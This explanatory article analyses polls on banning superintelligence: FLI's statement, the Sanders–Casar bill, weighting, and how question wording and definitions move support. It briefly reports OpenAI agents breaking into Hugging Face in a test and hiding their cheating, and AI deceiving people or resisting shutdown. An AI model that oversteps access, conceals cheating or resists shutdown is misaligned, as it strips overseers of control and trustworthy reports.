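# Polls on banning superintelligence and how question wording changes their results

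## What a superintelligence ban would prohibit, and how polls measure support

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places it one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could equal human reasoning. Some surveys call it superhuman AI instead. Since 2023, several pollsters have asked Americans whether anyone should be allowed to build it, and have reported that most would rather prevent it, or at least delay it until it is proven safe. The meaning of these results depends on what each poll asked people to support, because "a ban on superintelligence" can refer to quite different policies.

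The case for a prohibition is mostly about control. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, writes that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years and warn that nobody knows how to control it. If people could not control such a system once it existed, they might be unable to correct a mistake, so supporters argue that the safety work has to come first. They also fear harms that could occur even if people kept control, such as mass unemployment and the loss of civil liberties. Many supporters still want AI for medicine and science, and object only to superintelligence, or to building it before anyone can make it safe.

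The most common objection to a ban is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Other critics think that talk of an AI apocalypse hypes the industry and distracts from AI's current effects on people. Some people who worry about superintelligence also hesitate to support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

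### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

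Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported that more than 800 people had signed at the launch, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter for that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the count at almost 65,000. In 2023 FLI had published a letter asking for only a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the industry largely ignored it.

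The Statement describes a conditional ban, a prohibition that ends when a stated condition is met. Its supporters disagree about whether to call it a ban. FLI used the word in its newsletter's title, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, insisted that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are defensible, but poll respondents may well answer differently depending on whether they hear the Statement described as a "ban" or as a proposal to "require adequate safety measures".

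The two conditions are loosely defined. Nobody has the job of certifying a scientific consensus, and the Statement sets no threshold for public buy-in. Polls are normally evidence about whether people support a proposal, but under the buy-in condition they could also become evidence about whether the prohibition should end.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, meaning one with no condition for lifting it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause development of advanced AI, a broader class of systems that is much closer to being built, until a new federal Department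 of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published when they announced the bill, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By the time they introduced the bill three weeks later, on 23 September, they had narrowed the definition. Their summary then covered AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

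Removing the word "match" makes the definition considerably narrower. Under the first wording, a system as good as a person at many kinds of work would count as superintelligence. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the first definition might have covered an existing product. The later definition sets a higher bar but doesn't specify whether systems are compared with average people or the best experts, while FLI's definition specifies "all humans".

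Under a second test in both versions of the bill, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. The ban also covers what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. If regulators read the deception test broadly, it could cover systems that exist today. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and, Axios reports, tried to hide their cheating. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. How much the bill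 prohibited would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted these tests.

Some violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Companies could also lose their authorization to operate. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, the sponsors' answer to the objection about China.

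*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reported on 2 December that Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. But the November elections gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, once the newly elected members take their seats. The definition could change again when he does.

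A pollster asking about support for "the Sanders bill" has to describe a permanent ban, a temporary pause, a new department and prison terms in a sentence or two, and has to choose a definition of superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, Sanders briefly defined it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". That is easier to understand than the bill's wording, but it makes loss of control part of the definition. If the question leaves the word undefined, respondents who follow the news might take a ban on superintelligence for a ban on AI, because in September 2026 President Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

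### From a question to a percentage

A survey's population is the group the pollster wants to describe, such as all US adults or only registered voters. The pollster cannot interview everyone, so a smaller group, the sample, represents the population. For example, a survey that FLI released alongside its Statement sampled 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Samples rarely match the population. Suppose that half of all adults are over 50, but 700 of the 1,000 people in a sample are. Suppose also that 80% of the older respondents support a ban and 50% of the younger ones do. A plain count gives 560 plus 150 supporters, or 71%. The pollster corrects for this by weighting, which makes each answer from an under-represented group count for more and each answer from an over-represented group count for less. In general, if $y_i$ is 1 for a respondent who supports the ban and 0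 for one who does not, and $w_i$ is that respondent's weight, then

$$\text{weighted support} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here each older respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.3, about 1.67. The two age groups then count equally, and support comes to 65% even though nobody changed an answer. But weighting can only correct imbalances that the pollster knows about and adjusts for. If people who worry about AI are more willing to take surveys about it, weighting by age will not necessarily correct for that.

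Respondents can only pick from the listed answers or skip the question, so the answer choices partly determine what a poll's percentages measure. Pollsters publish the exact questions and overall percentages in a document called the topline, which is useful to check because summaries can depart from the original wording. In its press release, FLI reports that 64% of respondents think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while Axios reports that 64% support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development. Those are different policies, and readers can find out which one respondents endorsed by reading the question.

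Most published polls report a margin of error, the range of chance variation that comes from questioning a sample rather than the whole population. It does not cover errors caused by how the questions are worded or by who volunteers to take part.

### Why comparing two polls is not enough

A wording effect is a difference in results that comes from how the pollster phrased the question. The tempting way to look for one is to take two published polls with different wordings and subtract. Say that one firm found 55% support for a ban in October 2025 and another found 68% in September 2026, with a different question. (Both numbers are invented.) Thirteen points looks like a large wording effect. But the second firm questioned different people, perhaps recruited and weighted in another way, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into a company. Its earlier questions may have put respondents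 in a more worried mood. Roughly:

$$\text{gap between two polls} = \text{wording} + \text{people} + \text{date} + \text{context} + \text{chance}$$

The terms can even cancel, so two polls that agree are no proof that wording made no difference.

A split-sample experiment removes most of these terms. The pollster takes one sample, in one survey, and lets a computer assign each respondent at random to version A or version B of the question. Everything else stays the same, including the questions that come before. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, in party, in what they have read about AI, and in all the things that nobody thought to measure. What remains is

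$$\text{gap between two random groups} = \text{wording} + \text{chance},$$

and the chance term shrinks as the groups grow.

Random assignment is not the same thing as random selection. A pollster might recruit everyone from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, and end up with a group more anxious about technology than the country at large. Both halves would share that anxiety. The *level* of support could then be wrong in each half while the *gap* between them still gave a fair estimate of the wording effect among those people. (It might be larger or smaller among people who never join panels.)

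Asking everyone both versions would bias the comparison, because a person's first answer affects their second. Someone who has just supported a ban may repeat that answer to seem consistent, or may realize that the pollster is testing the wording.

If 70% support a ban under one wording and 50% under another, a well-run experiment shows that the wording changes support by about 20 points. It does not show which wording is right, so it does not establish that true support is 50%, 70%, or the 60% in between.

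### The parts of a question

A poll question about superintelligence can affect how people answer through its definition of the technology, the measure it proposes, the condition for ending that measure, the arguments it includes, and the answer options. The two invented questions below differ in all five.

*Version A.* "Superintelligence is AI that would be smarter than all humans and could escape our control. Would you support or oppose a law against building it until scientists agree that it is safe?"

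*Version B.* "Some companies are working on AI that would outperform people at most mental tasks. Supporters say it could speed up medical research. Critics say it could escape human control. What should the government do?"

| Part | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Smarter than all humans and able to escape control | Outperforms people at most mental tasks |
| Measure | A law against building it | A ban, safety testing or no government action |
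| Condition | The law ends when scientists agree that it is safe | None: the ban is permanent |
| Arguments | One danger, placed inside the definition | One benefit and one danger |
| Answer choices | Support; oppose | Ban it permanently; allow it with safety testing; leave it to companies; not sure |

Someone might think that companies should not build superintelligence until they can show that it is safe, and should be free to build it afterwards. She would support the law in version A, but in version B she would probably choose safety testing, because a permanent ban is more than she wants. Her answer would add to a majority for prohibition in one poll and count against it in the other, even though her opinion is the same in both. A large gap between the two versions could therefore arise without anyone being confused or changing their mind.

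If a pollster compared these two versions, the result would show the combined effect of all their differences. To measure the effect of one part, the pollster has to vary it while holding the others fixed, or test the parts in every combination. Five parts with two forms each make 32 combinations. With 2,000 respondents, only about 62 people would see each one, but the pollster could still estimate the average effect of any single part by pooling the combinations and comparing the roughly 1,000 people who saw one form of it with the roughly 1,000 who saw the other. The bigger problem is that some combinations make no sense. A permanent ban cannot also end when scientists agree, so a pollster cannot vary the measure and the condition entirely independently.

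## The surveys of 2023 to 2025 that reported majorities

### Two results of 63% in 2023

YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online between 2 and 6 September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates regulation to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Vox reported that 63% of the voters said regulation should aim to "actively prevent" superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* adds that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know.

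The accounts in PC Gamer and Vox leave it unclear whether the voters were asked about delaying superintelligence or preventing it. PC Gamer quotes the question as asking "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence", but both outlets report the answers as support for preventing it. Someone who wants ten more years of safety research before anyone builds superintelligence would agree that regulation should delay it but might well disagree that it should prevent it, while someone who never wants it built would probably agree with both. A question about delay should therefore attract at least as much support as one about prevention. If the voters read "delay", the headlines about prevention overstate what they endorsed.

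The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (13 September) and *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* (19 September) are press releases about the same survey, but neither includes the superintelligence item. Both link to a topline, where the exact question would show whether the poll asked about delaying superintelligence or preventing it, but neither Vox nor PC Gamer reproduces that question in full. The poll may have used both words, for instance if the question mentioned delay and one of the answers mentioned prevention. Together, the press accounts support the conclusion that 63% of the voters wanted regulation to hold superintelligence back, either temporarily or permanently.

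It is also unclear whether or how the poll defined superintelligence. Vox describes superintelligent AI as "a system that is smarter than humans" and adds that the companies call it AGI, and PC Gamer uses the two terms interchangeably. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because the AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 3.2 points, which could plausibly put the true figure between about 60% and 66%, still a majority.

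A different AIPI poll found less support for a more concrete proposal. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024, records that in July 2023 49% of voters supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. Perhaps voters liked the goal of preventing superintelligence more than a law that would stop research already under way. But the two polls questioned different people two months apart, so the 14-point gap is only weak evidence for this.

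A little earlier, between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes toward AI, had asked 1,099 US adults about a ban. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe the survey in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a supplement to the institute's series on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). They recruited respondents from Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other online panels, and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. In this case the exact wording is public. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans," and the institute reported 63% support. A second statement, proposing a global ban on data centers with enough capacity to train smarter-than-human systems, drew 64% agreement.

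Both statements describe an outright ban, so a respondent who only wanted to wait for proof of safety would seem to want a permanent ban if they agreed and no ban if they disagreed.

Although the AIPI and AIMS results are both 63%, they are percentages of different groups. AIPI's is a share of everyone in the sample, including the 21% who did not know. The AIMS surveys offer a "No opinion" answer, as the Sentience Institute notes in another report from the series, and Pauketat and colleagues count agreement only among respondents who had an opinion. If $u$ is the share with no opinion, then

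$$\text{agreement among all adults} = 63\% \times (1-u).$$

The table of results in the AIMS report gives only the percentage among people with an opinion, so it doesn't establish that 63% of all Americans supported this ban. If 10% of adults had no opinion, 57% of all adults agreed. If 21% had none, as in AIPI's poll, just under 50% agreed. Excluding undecided voters from AIPI's poll raises support there from 63% to 63/(63 + 16), or about 80%.

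The AIMS format may also have raised agreement. Respondents see only a statement that begins "I support", and some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The same survey allows a rough check on this, because respondents saw both the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and its reverse, which began "I oppose". Among people with an opinion on each, 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second. These add up to 108%, but the total could not exceed 100% if the same people had answered both consistently. The two groups with opinions may have differed slightly, but the most likely explanation is that some respondents agreed with both statements. This check does not show how much acquiescence raised the 63%, because the survey did not ask respondents whether they opposed the ban.

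We also cannot be sure what people thought they were banning. The researchers left "artificial general intelligence" undefined to see how people understood it, and about a third of respondents believed it already existed.

### An American poll on banning AI research and a British poll on banning superintelligence

The polling firm Public First questioned Americans about superintelligence in 2024 but reported no result on banning it. It did test a much broader ban, on new research into AI. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22% of US adults thought this ban should happen now, while 35% called it a bad idea. Respondents could also say that a policy was unnecessary for the moment but that they were open to it later. About half the population was open to even the least popular policies in the poll at some point.

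This ban would stop all AI research, including work on medical imaging and spam filters, so a respondent could reject it and still want nobody to build superintelligence. The result doesn't contradict the 63% figures from the year before, but it suggests that most people who agreed to ban superintelligence were not just expressing a wish to stop all AI research.

Twenty-three percent of Americans thought it was a good idea to try to create a superintelligence, which the report describes as "an AI significantly more intelligent than any human". The other 77% cannot all be counted as supporters of a ban, because they include people who were unsure, and someone can think that a project is unwise without wanting the government to forbid it. Of the respondents, 44% said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence. When Public First asked respondents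 to suppose that it arrived within thirty years, 47% thought it likely that it would seek power for itself and 40% that it would try to destroy human civilization, while only about 30% expected it to speed up economic growth radically.

Americans leaned less clearly against very capable AI in a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. According to AI Impacts, 31% supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" and 27% opposed it, which leaves about 42% who did neither. GovAI defined this as machines that could perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, a lower bar than superintelligence. GovAI also asked about developing the technology without proposing a law. Opinion may have changed between 2018 and 2023 because chatbots became popular, but the questions differ too much to measure the change.

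In Britain the nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, worked with YouGov on a survey of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. TIME broke the story three weeks later with Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*. The figures in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) include several measures that would slow or stop development:

| Measure | Support among UK adults |
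|---|---|
| Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |
| Prohibiting AI that could recursively improve itself | 63% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |

Because these percentages come from one survey, the differences between them cannot come from different samples or dates. Support is 13 points higher for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence than for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. The "quick development" wording is ambiguous in much the same way as AIPI's poll, since a person might want to halt development or only to slow it. Support is also 15 points higher for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment than for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. People may object more readily to an AI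 escaping than to its being very intelligent. The most popular measure, with 87% support, does not prohibit any kind of AI. BGR, relaying TIME's account, describes it as a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release.

This comparison is still weaker than a split-sample experiment, because the same people answered about many measures and the measures differ in several respects at once. ControlAI's summary also omits the question wording and the shares opposed. Without the shares opposed, readers can't tell whether opinion was lopsided, such as 60% to 10%, or divided, such as 60% to 40%.

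### What respondents read in the 2025 survey

The polls above included one or two questions on stopping superintelligence among many about other AI policies. The survey of 2,000 adults that FLI released shortly before its Statement on Superintelligence dealt with very advanced AI at much greater length. The firm Bryson Gillette conducted it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) says that the firm reached people online through text messages and a panel, selected all of them at random, and weighted the sample to represent the national population, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. (Selecting people at random from a panel still draws only on those who joined it.)

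Bryson Gillette did not leave respondents to work out the terms for themselves. They first read about "Expert-level AI", FLI's name for autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across many tasks, and answered questions about its benefits and risks. Then they read about "Superhuman AI", which the survey defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Six examples followed:

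- scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers
- new inventions in physics, biology, materials science and computing
- strategic planning that could outmaneuver human organizations, for example in business or a military campaign
- improving its own capabilities and designing better AI
- solving mathematical and philosophical problems that people have struggled with for centuries
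- coordinating complex global systems such as shipping

After the examples, respondents read that several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, intended to build superhuman AI. They also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or even weeks, because the systems might accelerate their own improvement. Finally, they read that people disagreed about whether to develop superhuman AI, with proponents expecting enormous benefits and critics warning of extreme risks.

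This introduction is more balanced than a one-line definition that includes a danger, such as Sanders's "operating independently beyond our control". Most of its six examples would appeal to many people, and its definition does not include loss of control. Parts of it are still likely to worry readers, particularly the military planning and the transition within weeks. It attributes the idea of a fast transition to "many AI researchers" without mentioning that others doubt it.

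Respondents then rated six possible benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it, and six possible risks as reasons not to. These are the shares who called each one a good reason:

| Reason to develop it | Share | Reason not to develop it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
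| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, aging and death | 58% | Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Exploring and colonizing space | 56% | Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

On average, about 60% of respondents accepted each benefit and about 65% accepted each risk. Majorities accepted every item on both lists, so many of the respondents who did not want anyone to build superhuman AI yet must still have thought that the benefits were good reasons to build it.

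It's impossible to tell from this survey whether the briefing changed respondents' answers, because no second group answered without it. Considering human extinction as a reason not to build superintelligence may have made respondents more cautious than usual, while considering an end to disease may have made them less cautious. Respondents had spent several minutes thinking about the subject with FLI's materials in front of them, so their answers may be a better guide to what Americans would think after hearing the issue discussed than to what they already thought in September 2025.

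### How the 64% adds up

The main result comes from a question about how developers should proceed with superhuman AI, on which each respondent could choose only one position. Bryson Gillette then sorted the positions into three classes, according to whether a person was "bought in" to continued development under current conditions. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the share who wanted the fastest option, which makes it possible to rebuild most of the distribution:

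| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% | Not bought in |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | about 34% | Not bought in |
| Ambiguous about development under current conditions | 16% | Ambiguous |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | Bought in |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | Bought in |
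| Outside the three classes, probably unsure | about 4% | None |

The figures marked "about" come from subtraction, so rounding could move each of them by a point or so. The 64% is the sum of the first two rows: 30% chose something like an outright ban, and about 34% chose something like a conditional one. Neither position has a majority on its own, but a majority holds the view they share, that nobody should build superhuman AI yet.

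Adding the two groups is fair for that purpose, because both object to development now. But if scientists one day agreed on how to build superhuman AI safely, the 34% would have what they asked for, while the 30%, if they meant their answer literally, would still want to stop it. A permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would divide the groups immediately, because only the 30% chose a position that matches it. Some of the 34% might accept a permanent ban if the alternative were no ban at all, but the question did not include that choice.

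One sentence on FLI's page attaches "(64%)" to the view that development should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and only then adds the people who would never allow it. A reader could easily conclude that 64% chose the conditional position, nearly twice the real share. The highlights at the top of the page correctly describe the figure as the sum of both groups.

In a separate set of items, 64% of respondents also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Both 64% figures are real and match by coincidence, which almost certainly explains why Axios and FLI's press release attached the same number to different policies. The pause item covered advanced AI in general, and because respondents rated each approach to AI development separately, they could support a pause along with other approaches.

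The main question also doesn't mention the government. "Should never be developed" describes an outcome, and a ban is one way to get it. Most people who want something never to happen would probably accept a law against it, but some might want companies to hold back voluntarily or doubt that any law would work. AIPI's item on the goal of regulation and the AIMS statement about banning are closer to questions about the law.

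People might also have answered "never" to mean that superhuman AI was impossible, rather than that it should not be built. The survey gives some reason to doubt that this was common, since 67% of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected progress or the government to prevent it. At least some of the 64% therefore expected superhuman AI to be developed but did not want it built yet.

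The 64% differ from other adults more by age and gender than by politics. Among them, 55% are women and 45% are 55 or older. Bryson Gillette describes their ideology as comparable to that of adults overall. Of the 16% who were bought in, two-thirds are men, 39% are under 35, and 22% work in technology. This group leans Republican.

### A discrepancy in the expert-level figures

Bryson Gillette asked the same question about expert-level AI and found lower opposition. The executive summary of its report gives the share of people who were bought in as "just under 1-in-10", but the later tables give 17%.

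The tables are almost certainly right. Bryson Gillette divided respondents into three groups by their score on a quiz about current AI, and gives each group's answers separately. Of the high scorers, who made up 24% of the sample, 18% were bought in on expert-level AI. The figures were 16% among the moderate scorers (61% of the sample) and 21% among the low scorers (15%). Weighting each group by its size gives

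$$0.24 \times 18\% + 0.61 \times 16\% + 0.15 \times 21\% \approx 17\%.$$

No weighted average of 16%, 18% and 21% can be below 10%. The class sizes also support 17% over 9%. With 57% not bought in, 22% ambiguous and 17% bought in, about 4% fall outside the three classes, the same as for superhuman AI. If only 9% had been bought in, that remainder would have been 12%. The intended wording in the summary may have been "just under 1-in-5", which fits 17%.

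The table behind this calculation contains an error of its own. Among high scorers, it gives 71% not bought in, 20% ambiguous and 18% bought in, which adds up to 109%. If the 71% is a misprint for 61%, the column adds up to 99% and the weighted average of those not bought in among all adults comes to 57%, matching the published total. If the 18% should instead be 9%, the column adds up to 100%, but that average comes to 59%, two points above the published total. The 71% is therefore more likely to be the mistake, and the 17% stands. The superhuman figures pass the same checks, since their columns stay below 100% and their weighted averages reproduce 64%, 16% and 16%.

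### What the surveys share and where their questions differ

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What people answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement (Pauketat and colleagues) | May to July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% agree, among people with an opinion |
| AI Policy Institute, YouGov | 2–6 September 2023 | 1,118 US voters | Regulation to prevent, or perhaps delay, superintelligence | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know |
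| Public First (Dupont and colleagues) | Published May 2024 | US adults | Trying to create a superintelligence | 23% call it a good idea |
| ControlAI, YouGov | 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | 60% support |
| Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 30% never, about 34% only once safe, 16% ambiguous, 16% bought in |

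Four of the five surveys reported between 60% and 64% for some kind of prohibition, across nearly two and a half years and two countries. Part of this agreement comes from how each organization calculated its percentage, so it isn't strong evidence that opinion stays the same however the question is asked. If we leave out undecided respondents everywhere, as the Sentience Institute did, the AIMS figure stays at 63%, FLI's rises to about 67% and AIPI's to about 80%. ControlAI's summary doesn't give enough information to recalculate its figure. The recalculated results are up to 17 points apart, and the highest comes from the poll whose question may have mentioned only a delay.

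Questions this different would be expected to produce that spread. AI Impacts also found that answers to similar questions in older polls about AI often diverged, which suggested that small differences in phrasing or context mattered. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, for example, half of respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. A year later, GovAI gave people a list of 15 possible global risks, and they ranked AI near the bottom.

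Still, only a small minority in each of these surveys supported building superintelligence without special restrictions, or a position close to it. In the FLI survey, 16% were supportive; in AIPI's poll, 16% disagreed with regulation to hold superintelligence back; and in Public First's, 23% thought creating it was a good idea. These numbers measure different things, but only a very large wording effect could turn any of them into a majority.

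The surveys give much weaker evidence about which restriction people want. Only FLI offered a permanent ban and a ban until superintelligence is safe as separate answers, and the people who objected to development split almost evenly between them. If AIMS had offered both choices, many of the 63% who agreed to a ban might have chosen the conditional one. We can't assume FLI's proportions hold for a different sample from two years earlier, but the AIMS result can't rule out a similar split, because its single statement didn't distinguish between the two kinds of ban. The same applies to the 60% in Britain.

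The policy is also vague about who would act and where. AIPI asked about regulation in general. One AIMS statement proposed a ban without saying who would impose it, though the data-center statement specified a global ban. FLI's main question was only about what should happen. A voter who would support a treaty binding every country, but not an American law that left other countries free to continue, could therefore have sided with the majority in all three surveys.

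The AI Policy Institute's later report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June 2026 poll, reports that voters wanted the most powerful AI systems built only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. People who hope to see superintelligence one day and people who doubt that anyone could ever control it could both agree with this condition.

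## How the definition of superintelligence affects the answer

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and 44% of the Americans in Public First's 2024 survey had not known that leading laboratories were trying to create one. Such respondents have little to judge except the pollster's one- or two-sentence description. If one poll describes superintelligence as a brilliant scientist and another describes it as a machine that nobody can switch off, the two polls measure opinions about different things.

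This was probably truer of the early polls than of recent ones. By November 2026 the word "superintelligence" was in the news. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that "Superintelligence is arriving", and specified that he did not mean President Trump's new name for AI in general. People who have heard the word before taking a survey may already have a meaning in mind that differs from the pollster's.

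### What the definitions include

The 2025 FLI survey compared superhuman AI with the best human performance and listed abilities such as improving itself and outmaneuvering human organizations. Bryson Gillette used a shorter definition in a survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that this survey described such AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and gave research, strategy and persuasion as examples. "Smarter than humans" could mean smarter than a typical person or smarter than everyone. The newer definition adds persuasion and drops self-improvement, the ability that leads many researchers to expect a sudden jump in capability.

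Descriptions of the Sanders and Casar bill differ even more. Their first summary uses "match or exceed". The press release of the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses "surpass" and extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". In the summary, that ability is one the new federal agency would have companies remove, not part of the definition. A week later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* described the bill as banning programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist shutdown.

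The change from "or" to "and" matters. Imagine a system that is smarter than everyone but always switches off when told to. The press release would ban it, but the news description would not cover it. A mediocre program that blocks its own shutdown would also fall under the press release's ban and outside the news description. (The description is the outlet's own wording, not the question that the pollster asked.)

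| Definition | Standard of comparison | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | "Smarter than humans" | None |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, 2025 | Far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated, though some examples are alarming |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026, in Mousicos | Smarter than humans at nearly everything | None stated |
| Bill summary, Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds humans across many domains | Ability to disempower humanity also qualifies |
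| Press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders | Surpasses human intelligence | Ability to overthrow governments or subvert shutdown also qualifies |
| News description, Common Dreams | Surpasses human cognition | Must also resist shutdown |

### Why a danger in the definition raises support

Someone deciding whether to ban superintelligence has to judge whether people would keep control of it and, if not, whether anyone should be allowed to build it. A definition that states only a capability leaves both judgements to the respondent. If the definition says that the AI operates beyond human control, as Sanders's spoken definition did, the pollster has already made the first judgement, which is the main point of dispute between supporters and opponents of a ban.

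The size of the effect depends on how many people already expect to lose control. Let $q$ be the share who do, $s_1$ the support for a ban among them, and $s_0$ the support among everyone else. With a capability definition,

$$\text{support} = q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0.$$

If a danger definition persuades everyone that control would be lost, and the newly persuaded then answer like the people who always thought so, support for a ban is $s_1$, which is $(1-q)(s_1-s_0)$ more than under the capability definition. In Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey, 61% of voters said that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and this share can serve as $q$. If 75% of those voters ($s_1$) and 35% of the others ($s_0$) would support a ban (both figures are invented), support is 59% with the capability definition and 75% with the danger definition. This gap appears even though nobody in the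 example has changed their mind about whether to allow AI that escapes control.

Many people seem to think of AI as obedient. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". In the FLI survey, just under half of respondents knew that AI could already deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. For someone who thinks of AI as a tool, the phrase "resists shutdown" would considerably change what the question is about.

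A poll question that mentions danger can be fair. The bill bans systems that could disempower humanity, so a pollster who left this out would describe it inaccurately. But support for banning AI that could overthrow the government is poor evidence of support for banning AI that is only very clever. A list of capabilities isn't necessarily neutral either, because many readers will take "persuasion" and "outmaneuver human organizations" as threats.

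### Expert-level and superhuman AI in the same survey

The best available comparison of two definitions comes from the FLI survey, because the same 2,000 adults gave their position on both expert-level and superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute publishes the division among opponents of expert-level AI, which allows a full comparison:

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
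| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% | +13 |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% | about −6 |
| Total against developing it under current conditions | 57% | 64% | +7 |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% | −6 |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% | −1 |

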